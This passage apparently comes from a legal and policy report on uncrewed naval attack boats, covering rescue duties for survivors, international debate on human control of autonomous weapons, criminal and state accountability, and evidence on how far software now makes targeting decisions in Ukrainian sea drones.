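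States adopted Article 18 after the war without exempting submarines or banning them for their lack of space. The US Handbook requires a submarine to search for survivors as far as military exigencies permit. If searching would put the submarine in undue additional danger or prevent it from completing its mission, it should report the survivors' position at the first opportunity to someone who can help. The ICRC's 2017 commentary, which Just Security quotes, adds that a submarine may be able to leave rafts, food or water, or to send an alert once it has moved away.

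On 4 March 2026, the American submarine *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. The frigate reportedly sank within three minutes. Rescuers saved 32 of the roughly 130 people aboard and recovered more than 80 bodies. The Associated Press article *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026) reports that legal experts thought the attack was lawful but were unsure whether the submarine had done enough for the survivors.

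Just Security finds no breach even if the *Charlotte* sent no alert, because the frigate had made a distress call and rescuers arrived within an hour. Mark Nevitt, a former US Navy lawyer quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The sinking of IRIS Dena*, insists there is an "affirmative duty to rescue" and warns that neglecting it puts shipwrecked Americans at risk. Just Security is probably right that another alert would have changed little. But it assumes that the area was fairly safe, which makes it harder to explain why the submarine could not have left rafts.

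A ship or shore battery that fires a long-range missile may never see its target. Such missiles cannot rescue anyone, but no treaty bans them for that reason. The party that fired still has a duty to rescue survivors, and must use whatever ships, aircraft or communications it has.

### "All possible measures" without a crew

The table compares what each attacker can do for survivors.

| | Submarine | Long-range missile | Uncrewed boat |
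|---|---|---|---|
| See survivors | Sometimes | No | Yes, if a boat or aerial drone remains |
| Take people aboard | Very few | No | Not the current attack boats |
| Leave rafts | Sometimes, if it can surface | No | Only if the navy has fitted them |
| Report the position | Yes, when it is safe to transmit | The launching force can | The operator can |
| Crew at risk near the survivors | Yes | No | No |

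An uncrewed boat can do less than a submarine to rescue survivors, but its operator has fewer excuses for not reporting their location. States limit the duty to help survivors when doing so would endanger the rescuers, though Barker shows that they word this limit differently. The British manual requires measures "consistent with their own security", while under the Pentagon's manual personnel are not expected to take "undue risk". According to the ICRC's commentary, the duty ceases only if there is a major risk to personnel.

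None of these limits would normally excuse an operator ashore from reporting survivors' position, because doing so puts nobody in danger. The US Handbook's exception for military exigencies could excuse silence in more cases, for example if the message would reveal other boats still on their way to a target. That reason no longer applies once the attack ends. According to the ICRC's commentary, deliberately leaving survivors without help may amount to wilful killing, a grave breach of the Convention.

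Ukraine may not want to call a Russian rescue centre directly, but it could send the survivors' position through a neutral state or the ICRC. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) warns that the rights of neutral rescue services near a war zone are poorly defined, and that jamming of satellite navigation is a growing problem for rescuers. Jamming used to protect a port from uncrewed boats may therefore slow the search for the port's defenders in the water. The IMRF expected to publish practical guidance for rescue services in 2026.

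Longworth and Dalman suggest that the two sides could make local arrangements for rescue where armed boats operate. This would extend Article 18, which requires, whenever circumstances permit, such arrangements only for besieged or encircled areas.

The operators can also hold back a second strike. They may hit a warship again while it is still fighting, even though this will put more people in the water. Once the crew has taken to the lifeboats and the ship is sinking, another explosion would gain almost nothing and could kill protected people.

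It is less clear how an attacker should treat a second warship that stops to help. In September 1914 a German submarine torpedoed the British cruiser *Aboukir*, then sank the *Hogue* and the *Cressy*, which had stopped to rescue its crew. More than 1,400 men died. Longworth and Dalman say that armed boats must be able to distinguish military vessels used for rescue, such as temporary medical transports. But the San Remo Manual's list of exempt vessels does not include ordinary warships that have stopped to pick up survivors, so they are probably still lawful targets. Even so, an attacker that waited for the rescuers and then struck them could hardly claim to have taken all possible measures for the people in the water.

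## What human control the law requires, and who answers for an attack

No treaty in force requires "meaningful human control" over an attack. The British campaign group Article 36 brought this policy term into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It means roughly that someone knows enough about an attack, and has enough power to intervene, for the attack to remain that person's decision. A Reuters report that the Indian news site ThePrint carried in March 2026 described binding international standards specific to such weapons as "virtually non-existent".

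States have come closer to agreement in non-binding texts. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. In its 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the group found that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". If so, the older rules on targeting already require some control, though the word "control" does not appear in them.

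The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. Software that only navigates, or locks on to a ship that an operator has already chosen, does not make a boat autonomous in this sense, so it falls outside this debate. A boat that searches a stretch of sea and picks out a ship itself is autonomous, even if a person told it what kind of ship to look for.

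### From targeting law to human control

The argument that existing law implies human control starts from the fact that the rules on attacks bind people. The experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that the law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Hardly anyone disputes this, and it means that a commander cannot defend an attack by saying that the software judged the target lawful. But it does not settle when a person must make that judgement or how much they must know.

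The next premise is that people must judge each attack individually, because a merchant ship's status can change with its cargo and proportionality depends on the circumstances. Neither a favourable weapons review nor a standing order to treat tankers as targets can therefore replace that judgement. Attacks on warships require less judgement because warships remain military objectives from one day to the next. But the legality of an attack still depends on where the ship is, and a boat searching for corvettes would have recognised the *Merkury* just as well in Benghazi harbour, where Ukraine had no right to attack it, as on the open sea.

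Someone must therefore know enough about an attack to judge it. Nobody can weigh the risk to civilians without some idea of which ships will be near the target. Most of the disagreement is about how much knowledge is enough. According to the ICRC, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than the Protocol, which does not demand certainty. No human crew could guarantee that it would never mistake a ship. The ICRC softens the standard by asking users to account for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Under this softer standard, a commander must know what kinds of ship could trigger a strike and have good reason to expect that mistakes will be very rare.

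These premises support requiring informed judgement before the attack, but they do not by themselves require a person to watch it. The argument that a person must be able to intervene rests on the separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An attacker can object that this duty covers only what is feasible, and that nobody can call back an unguided torpedo. The ICRC replies that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed.

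That reply is especially strong for attack boats, because an operator can often steer the same boat remotely. If the link is good and software control is merely convenient, a navy that stops watching has given up a feasible precaution. If jamming prevents remote control, the navy has a better case for using software, but it must still consider whether another weapon would work or whether the attack should wait.

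### The mine objection

Navies have used contact mines for well over a century, and no person decides which ship sets one off. The ICRC calls victim-triggered mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. If the law required a person to judge each explosion, sea mines would be illegal, but Hague Convention VIII only restricts them. This defeats the strictest version of the argument for human control, in which a person must approve every strike as it happens.

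The example of naval mines is much less damaging to the claim that someone must be able to judge the attack in advance. An officer who lays an anchored minefield knows where the mines are and can find out which ships use those waters. The mines stay in place, and the 1907 rules require them to become harmless if they break loose. Notice of the minefield gives merchant captains a chance to avoid the area. The officer has therefore controlled the conditions under which a ship could hit a mine, even though he or she never sees the ship that does.

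A boat that searches for targets has fewer of these safeguards, because it moves and its owner gives no notice of where it is going. Limits on place, time and target type have to make up for this. A limit on place keeps the boat in waters with few protected ships. A time limit keeps the commander's information current and restricts how far the boat can go. At 80 kilometres an hour, a boat free to go in any direction could reach any point in an area of about 140 square kilometres in five minutes and about 20,000 square kilometres in an hour, because the area grows with the square of the time. A limit on target type relies on software that may be able to tell a ferry from a corvette, which a contact mine cannot do.

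How strict each limit should be depends on the others. A boat confined to the entrance of a closed naval harbour might wait for a day without much risk to civilians, while in a shipping lane ten minutes could be too long. Hague Convention VIII, the treaty on naval mines, sets no maximum period for an anchored mine that stays in place, so someone defending the use of autonomous boats can fairly argue that existing law has tolerated long unattended waits.

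The ICRC also cites land mines as evidence that states can conclude that limits on a weapon's use have failed. States restricted land mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 most decided that only a ban on anti-personnel mines would be enough. The precedent is weaker at sea, because states have never banned naval mines and the 1996 protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines.

### How large is one attack?

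If people must make a judgement for each attack, the number of judgements depends on what counts as one attack. Sending one boat against one identified patrol ship is clearly one attack. But if a commander releases ten boats into a stretch of sea for six hours, with software set to strike any landing ship, this could be one attack, ten attacks, or a new attack each time a boat selects a ship. Additional Protocol I defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary".

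Treating the whole operation as one attack would let a single decision at the start cover everything that followed. It could also change the proportionality assessment. If one of the landing ships were old and nearly useless, and lay beside a crowded ferry, the expected harm to the passengers might be excessive compared with the value of sinking that ship, but not compared with the value of destroying the entire flotilla. The ICRC lists eleven countries, including Australia, Britain, France and the United States, that assess military advantage by looking at the attack as a whole.

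The ICRC considers it a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a specific object. Several strikes may count as one attack only if they belong to a concerted operation with definite limits. The ICRC gives the example of a group of loitering weapons that destroy radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. By the same reasoning, strikes by ten boats sent against a flotilla at a known anchorage could count as one attack, but strikes by ten boats hunting for any landing ships that appear over six hours probably could not, because sinking one ship would not necessarily be connected to sinking the next.

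The ICRC also holds that the attack begins at activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human input to select and engage a target. If the attack began only when the software picked out a ship, no one taking part could assess whether it was lawful. This argument is sensible, though it reasons backwards from the result the ICRC wants. The ICRC supports it with the example of the 1996 landmine protocol, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine, but that protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

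Under this approach, a boat that leaves port under remote control and later switches to searching on its own begins its attack at the switch. The commander can therefore use everything the boat and any aerial drones have seen on the way. But if the switch comes five hours before the likely strike, the commander must judge what traffic to expect over those five hours, including any ferry on a published timetable.

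### The Red Cross proposal and the American standard

The ICRC wants a new treaty because it thinks existing law "does not hold all the answers" and because states disagree about what that law requires. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, in places without civilians, and would limit the duration, area and scale of their use. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. Failing that, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

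Under these rules, a boat could hunt for corvettes in a closed naval anchorage, but not for tankers, which become targets only through their use or intended use. The ban on targeting people would not protect a warship merely because it has a crew. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon triggered by a ship's outline would fall outside that wording, but a machine gun aimed by software at sailors on deck would be banned.

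The United States uses a more flexible standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and American officials have said that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and why to send a boat, and need not control it manually. The directive is internal Pentagon policy, so breaching it is not in itself a breach of international law.

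The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Both approaches rely on limits that people set in advance, so they are closer than their slogans make them sound. But the American approach excludes no class of target, so it could allow a boat to search for tankers if the commander had good enough reasons to believe that every tanker in the area was a lawful target.

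### Russia, Ukraine and other naval powers

Russia's delegate accepted at a preparatory session in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that human control helps to ensure compliance, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. On that view, a Russian admiral could satisfy the requirement with any procedure Russia considered sufficient, and other countries would have no agreed standard by which to criticise it.

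Türkiye, which controls access to the Black Sea, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate told the experts that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase. France, by contrast, supported banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others in the later United Nations session, and was open to negotiating an instrument. Britain and China both wanted further work that all sides could accept. India favoured continued deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

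Ukraine has published no known standard for how much human control its attack boats require. Russian jamming gives it a reason to make the boats more autonomous, but it also has a reason to keep humans in control, because lost boats and mistaken strikes weaken its neighbours' support.

### What the UN experts agreed

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must". One was to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. The table compares the draft with the ICRC's proposal and the American directive.

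| | ICRC proposal | US directive, 2023 | Experts' draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military by nature only | No class excluded | "Military objects" only |
| Area and time | Strict limits, with no civilians present | In line with the commander's and operator's intentions | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter |
| If something goes wrong | People can switch it off, or it disables itself | It stops or asks the operator if it cannot keep within its limits | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
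| Weapons that target people | Banned | Not banned | No specific ban |
| Legal force | Proposed treaty | Department policy | None |

By July 2026 the chair's draft no longer included the limit on targets. In August the ICRC asked the group to restore it by limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as warships. It also wanted a ban on weapons that target people. The experts adopted their final report by consensus in a session that began on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", so the limit is unlikely to have returned.

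The report contains a requirement of control and human judgement, and the delegates' statements in the United Nations transcript give a fair idea of its scope. Italy described the control as direct or indirect, which would allow a commander to set limits beforehand and not watch what follows. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise control. France named several subjects the experts had left for later, including reviews of modified weapons, weapons that change their own mission parameters, and how accountability would work in practice.

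The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter most for attack boats. Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how the group understood the definition, according to the United Nations transcript. He distinguished between people picking out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and people giving the weapon a class of targets from which it chooses. Boats sent against three landing ships that an officer has identified at anchor would seem to fall outside the definition, while boats sent to find any landing ship off Novorossiysk would fall within it. However, he also said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a boat able to search by class might count as autonomous even when an officer has picked its targets.

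### The review conference of November 2026

The parent convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

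Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia, but the agreed wording supports the main point that either country can block a binding text again in 2028.

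None of this work has produced a rule specific to the sea. The December 2025 draft covers weapons on land, at sea and in the air without distinction, and it doesn't address neutral waters, boats adrift or surrender by ships. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual by the research institute UNIDIR that includes scenarios at sea. The manual helps governments think through existing law but creates no obligations. The only treaty rules written for weapons that navies leave unattended at sea are still those of 1907 on mines and torpedoes.

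### What the state answers for

Suppose a navy releases a boat to search for landing ships. Its software mistakes a ferry for one, and the boat rams the ferry, killing passengers. The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not establish which people are responsible or for what.

The case against the state is the easiest to make. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation where the case demands it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of all its organs, even those that exceed their orders, so it matters little whether a navy or a security service sent the boat. A claimant has to show that the state's people sent it and that the attack broke a rule, but does not usually have to prove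 intent.

The state may still have a defence if its navy took every feasible precaution, because it can argue that an honest and reasonable mistake broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake excuses the state or only the individual. A state can also compensate victims without anyone establishing who was at fault. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States later agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, and nobody stood trial.

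### Commanders, operators and developers

A prosecutor would have to prove much more to convict the commander. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The commander in this example meant to sink a landing ship. The Statute generally defines knowledge to include awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who knew that the software misidentified half the ships it flagged comes much closer to having that awareness than one who expected one error in a thousand.

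Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for its gravest breaches. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word to include recklessness, which means consciously accepting a serious risk. A commander who released the boat into a ferry route, knowing it might hit a ferry but hoping it would not, might be guilty on this test but not under the Rome Statute. Carelessness alone is not enough for guilt under either.

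Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are answerable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate in this sense and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if an operator or staff officer committed one, for example by deliberately widening the target list to include ferries.

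For an operator who steers the boat, the main evidence is what the screen showed and what the operator did next. An order from above is no defence if it was manifestly unlawful. An operator who was only supervising is harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to show that this person could see the mistake, had a working link and enough time to turn the boat away, had a duty to do so, and let the attack continue with the required intent or knowledge. An operator who sees the ferry clearly and does nothing for a minute may be guilty, but one whose video froze is very unlikely to be. If nobody supervised the boat, the person who activated it is in much the same position as the commander, and the case depends on what that person knew at the time.

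Developers are the hardest to prosecute. They may have written the code years earlier, without any particular attack in mind, and a programming error is not a war crime. The Rome Statute punishes a helper who acts "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a company selling recognition software will rarely have that purpose. An engineer who adjusts the software for a particular raid, knowing that its targets are civilian ships, would be easier to prosecute. Victims' families might instead sue the company for a defective product, but many countries limit claims that arise from combat or military contracts.

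Intent is hardest to show when several people each know part of the danger. An engineer may know the software's error rate and an intelligence officer the ferry timetable, while the commander has seen only a summary of each. Criminal law judges each person by what they knew themselves, so there may be nobody to convict even when the organisation as a whole has failed seriously. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states train their personnel in the limits of the software, give them controls they can understand, and investigate incidents. These measures would also produce evidence, because a commander who had taken the training would find it hard to claim they didn't know the error rate.

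There may be no international court to hear the case. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court on 1 January 2025 but declared that for seven years it does not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Russia is not a member, although the court can try Russians for crimes on Ukrainian territory. In March 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Admiral Sokolov, the former Black Sea Fleet commander, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Any court would also have trouble obtaining evidence. An explosive boat destroys its cameras and computer when it hits, so the best record of the attack is whatever data it sent ashore, which the attacking side holds.

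## Where human control over attack boats is weakening

In the best-documented boat attacks, a person chose the target and steered the boat at it. Software now does part of this work, mainly in recognising ships and in steering the last stretch before impact, where jamming can cut the operator's link to the boat. Public accounts seldom establish whether a person or software made each decision. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, staged demonstrations and video that armed forces chose to release.

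### How people use the word "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to who made a decision. After a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 sank a Russian boat in September 2026, the headline of Cawley's *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (2026) also credited "a remote weapon turret". An operator aims such a turret from a distance, so the Ukrainian boat was hardly autonomous when it fired. Military Times (2026) calls the SBU's boats "autonomous vessels", but in their coverage of an October 2025 demonstration of the Sea Baby, Lukatsky and Gatopoulos reported that a crew operates the boats from a van equipped with screens.

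The fighting in the Black Sea mostly supports the claim that small remotely controlled boats can drive back a fleet. Writing in a Romanian military journal, Crăciun (2026) goes further and treats it as confirming that the autonomous drone is the key technology of the new naval war. "Autonomy" sometimes means only how long a boat can stay at sea, as in a specification in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that gives early Ukrainian boats an "autonomy" of up to 60 hours.

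The Georgetown Security Studies Review gives a more careful account, describing Ukraine as relying on human-in-the-loop control through satellite links and calling the result "semi-autonomous precision". There is no firm public evidence that any attack boat has chosen and attacked a target by itself in combat, which would make it autonomous in the ICRC's sense, though armed forces would have reasons to keep this secret.

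### One attack, decision by decision

The table follows a Ukrainian attack from planning to impact.

| Decision | Who or what decides in boats now in use | Best public evidence | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of target to attack | Commanders | Interviews, official statements | Intact |
| How to cross open water | Operator and autopilot | Published specifications, a minor defence site | Reduced, with little legal effect |
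| What ship is in view | Operator, with software marking ships | Interviews with unit commanders | Reduced |
| When to start the final run | A person gives the order | Press report from inside a unit | Intact in the known cases |
| How to steer the final run | Operator, and software in some trials | A think-tank report without details | Reduced, and possibly gone in some boats |
| When to fire a gun or missile | Operator | Press reports, a demonstration | Intact |
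| When to set off a ramming charge | Operator or a contact fuse | Second-hand descriptions | Depends on who steers |
| Whether to abort | Operator, while the link works | Boats that Ukraine lost to jamming | Gone once the link fails |

People still choose what to attack. In *Deadly AI sea drones take fight to Putin's navy* (Tucker, 2025), the commander of a Ukrainian military intelligence unit says the unit set out on 21 September 2025 to destroy radars on gas platforms that Russia had garrisoned. The unit's boats, called Katrans, carry software that draws coloured boxes around ships on the screen: red for military vessels, yellow for support craft, green for civilian vessels and white for those it has not classified.

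These labels give the engineers a small share in choosing targets, because the labels determine which ships the software is trained to colour red. The colours also don't match the legal categories. A "green" tanker may be a lawful target if it is carrying fuel to an army, and a "red" warship is not a lawful target if its crew has surrendered.

Software has taken over navigation more fully than any other task, but this change matters least for the law. StrategyPage's *Drone Sub Sinks Manned Sub* reports that a Magura has an autopilot, so nobody has to steer it across long stretches of open water. The 2023 specification in Novaya Gazeta Europe already listed satellite and visual navigation, as well as inertial navigation, which works out a boat's position from its own movements. Navigating without satellites may even help a commander obey the law, because the boat is less likely to stray into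 neutral waters when jamming begins.

### Recognising a ship

The commander of Group 13, which runs the Maguras, said in a December 2025 interview that target search was "part operator, part AI" (Associated Press, *As sea drones force Russia to retreat, Ukraine examines ways to launch*). In future, he said, a boat would search for a target by itself, distinguish civilian vessels from military ones and "make more of the decisions". This is fairly good evidence that the Maguras did not yet search for targets without an operator, since a unit commander has little reason to play down what his boats can do. But the interview is a year old and covers only one of Ukraine's services.

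Two months earlier, at the October 2025 demonstration, the SBU had made a stronger-sounding claim. Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said, in Lukatsky and Gatopoulos's paraphrase, that the new Sea Babies had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting systems". The SBU was presenting its own product, in a programme that depends partly on public donations, and it has published no test results.

Even if the claim is true, it supports no more than a rating of "reduced" for this step. "Assisted" suggests that the operator still decides. "Friend or foe" is also a narrower distinction than the law requires. Software that recognises Ukrainian boats can prevent Ukraine from sinking its own craft, but a neutral freighter is neither friend nor foe, and an enemy hospital ship is exempt from attack even though it belongs to the foe.

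The New York Times returned to the subject on 30 September 2026, in a report that appeared in Lithuanian as Varenikova and Kulish's *Naujas Rusijos siaubas* (2026). According to the Ukrainian outlet TSN, the report credits "remotely controlled" explosive boats with sinking about a third of the Black Sea Fleet and describes newer boats that can work without GPS. A summary by iPress adds that 27 Ukrainian companies are developing new sea platforms and that new technology appears almost every month. The summary covers boats that launch aerial drones and interceptors but does not mention software that chooses targets. An omission from a summary is weak evidence, but a boat that chose its own targets would have been a more striking development than most of those the summary includes.

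How the software is trained matters as much as its role. Katran engineers worked partly from propaganda footage of naval craft on state television from Dagestan, a Russian republic on the Caspian Sea. Such footage probably shows warships in good light and includes few ferries or fishing boats. It may help software find a corvette but provide little information about the ships it must not attack.

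Ukraine's armed forces have also collected millions of annotated images over tens of thousands of missions, according to *From cloud to kill zone* (Kasapoğlu, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. That total covers the whole war, so it doesn't show how many of the images are of ships.

### The final run, firing and aborting

In the raids that outsiders can partly reconstruct, a person also gave the order to attack. Tucker describes a group of Maguras that waited at sea while the Katrans attacked the gas platforms, until the order came to strike the Russian coast. It is less clear what happens after such an order.

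Kasapoğlu finds that Ukraine has increasingly experimented with automation, especially in the final phase of an attack. The report does not establish how many boats used it or what the software was allowed to do. If the software only followed a ship that an operator had already picked out, a person still chose the target but might not have been able to withdraw that choice. If the software picked out the ship, people no longer controlled the most important decision, which was what to attack.

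*Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes groups of three to five Maguras that can surround a ship autonomously and that human operators can detonate from a console. This account is second-hand and does not say that the boats have done this in battle. StrategyPage describes fuses at the bow that work on contact. Both descriptions may be correct, but the last human decision comes at a different point in each. A remotely steered boat with a contact fuse explodes because someone kept it on course, so the operator must decide whether to call off the attack while the boat can still turn away.

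Human control is easier to see with guns and missiles. Katran operators select, arm and launch each weapon. The software calculates range and other factors and advises on the best method of attack. Operators can reject this advice, but they can't treat it as an independent check, because it comes from the same system that coloured the ship red. A tired operator who has seen the software identify many ships correctly may stop looking closely at the picture.

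Human control is weakest when an attack has to be aborted. A remotely steered boat is easier to abort than most missiles because its operator can turn it away until the last seconds, but only while the link between them works.

### Loss of link

Ukraine kept people in control mainly for practical rather than legal reasons. According to Kasapoğlu, human-in-the-loop control was more adaptable than full autonomy and quicker to bring into service, and two-way satellite links made it possible throughout a mission. The same considerations could favour software control if jamming of those links becomes more effective.

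The earlier the link to an attack boat fails, the less time a human has to control it. The time lost is the remaining distance divided by the boat's speed. At 40 knots, a boat covers one nautical mile in 90 seconds. The figures in the table apply if the boat keeps going after the link fails, and the table includes a hypothetical ferry sailing at 15 knots.

| Distance to the target when the link fails | Time in which nobody can abort | Distance the ferry covers in that time |
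|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 90 seconds | 0.4 nautical miles |
| 3 nautical miles | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 nautical miles |
| 10 nautical miles | 15 minutes | 3.8 nautical miles |

The two cases also differ in what the operator has seen. A boat's low camera has a horizon of about 1.35 nautical miles, so an operator who loses the link one mile out has probably seen the ship and had at least half a minute to look at it. Ten miles out, the camera would usually not have shown the target yet, so the operator would be relying on an aerial drone or earlier intelligence. In the 15 minutes that follow, a ferry that was far from the target could move close to it.

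A boat that loses its link can stop. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left uncrewed US Navy boats bobbing off California. Stopping protects the ship ahead, but in wartime it leaves a boat drifting with explosives aboard, like those Ukraine lost before the explosion at Constanța. The outage also shows that control can fail without enemy action. A navy that uses a commercial network depends on the company's equipment and, as Ukraine found in 2023, on its decisions.

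A boat might also destroy itself. Lukashevych said the new Sea Babies had several layers of self-destruct systems, whose stated purpose was to prevent capture. Such a system might destroy a boat as an enemy approaches, even if a rescue boat or a neutral patrol vessel is alongside. Whether it also makes a lost boat safe for passing ships depends on when and where it goes off.

### Several boats for each operator

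No navy has published how many attack boats one person controls in combat. The SBU's van holds a crew, and one operator told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos that the crew's cohesion was probably the most important thing. Group 13 uses suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches. Katran operators wear goggles that show the view all around one craft. These arrangements suggest, but do not prove, that each boat has at least one operator during an attack.

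The number of boats in a raid doesn't show how closely people controlled each one either. Ukraine said it used seven at Benghazi, but they could have had seven operators or two. A small team can give each boat someone's full attention if it sends them in one after another, but if they arrive together, the team has to divide its attention or rely on software.

Suppose one operator supervises five boats approaching five ships at the same time at 40 knots. Each boat reaches its ship about two minutes after the ship's waterline comes over the camera's horizon. If the operator divides that time equally, each ship gets 24 seconds, less the time spent switching between pictures. The operator could technically veto every attack, but would probably have to accept most of the software's proposals.

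The Group 13 commander said he wanted AI to improve targeting and reduce the operator's workload. A lighter workload can give an operator more time to study one ship, but it can also lead a commander to assign that operator more boats, which uses up the extra time. A navy that claims to keep a human on the loop would therefore have to show how many decisions that person faces at once, as well as whether the console has a veto button.

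### Fights with aircraft and other boats

Aircraft give an operator even less time. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 40 seconds. Even so, the Magura V7, which most accounts credit with shooting down a Russian fighter in May 2025, was a "remote-controlled speedboat" (Varenikova, *Ukraine Says It Has Stepped Up Its Drone Game, Again*, 2025). Its heat-seeking missile steered itself after launch, but a person chose to fire it. This kind of missile guidance is decades old and much easier to supervise than a boat that selects its own targets.

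The boat duel of September 2026 was slower. Sutton identified the remote turret as a Norwegian Kongsberg Protector. According to Warsight, the Ukrainian boat itself detected and destroyed the Russian one. Reporters often write this way, which leaves open whether the boat's software or its operator noticed the target. The Ukrainian Navy had intelligence from HUR beforehand, so at least the search did not depend on the boat alone.

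Navies have the best case for automatic fire when defending against uncrewed attackers, because nobody is aboard the target. In April 2026, Ukraine's 412th Brigade used an interceptor drone launched from an uncrewed boat against Russia's Shahed attack drones, which Military Times (2026) reported as the first success of its kind. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces described such boats as an extra layer of protection for cities. If such a boat fired automatically at Shaheds, the main danger would be that its software could mistake a crewed aircraft for one of them.

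The danger is greater on the surface because a small fast boat at night may carry explosives, smugglers or a family, and software that fires automatically at attack boats would have to tell them apart within seconds. A navy might introduce automatic fire for fights in empty waters and later leave it switched on near a port. Human control would then weaken without any change to the boat, because the commander's assumption that only uncrewed craft were nearby would no longer be true.

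### Boats that release aerial drones

A boat that launches aerial drones increases the number of decisions in a mission, because each drone has its own route, target and moment of attack. The two Katrans in the platform raid carried thirteen aerial drones between them. Their operators might have full control of the boats but too few pilots for the drones, unless they launched the drones in turn.

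Links can also fail at more than one point. Military Times reports that some of the drones the Sea Baby carries are guided by fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. But the cable presumably runs only from the drone to the boat, and the pilot is ashore, so jamming the boat's own link could still cut off the pilot. Ракурс's *Американцы сделали из морского дрона миниатюрный авианосец для FPV-дронов* describes a similar chain on an American boat, the Quickfish, which connects aerial drones to a satellite channel. If that channel fails while several drones are in the air, the operators lose control of all of them at once.

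These aerial drones may also attack people directly. The Katran unit's commander described how remotely piloted drones hunted Russian marines who had run out onto the burning platform. Marines are lawful targets unless they are wounded or surrendering, and a pilot needs a clear picture and a few seconds' thought to notice either. Human control was intact in principle in this case, but software that attacked anything shaped like a person would remove it where the law requires the most careful judgement.

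Aerial drones can also strengthen control, as Russia's Gerans do when they show a boat's operator the target from above and relay commands.

### Missions far from the operator

Long missions weaken human control over attack boats. Distance alone does not, because an operator 2,000 kilometres away can see much the same picture over a satellite link as one on the nearest beach. Kasapoğlu calculates that a Sea Baby at nearly fifty knots could travel from Odesa to Sevastopol in less than four hours. The SBU now says the boat has a range of 1,500 kilometres, which would take almost 19 hours to cover at 80 kilometres an hour.

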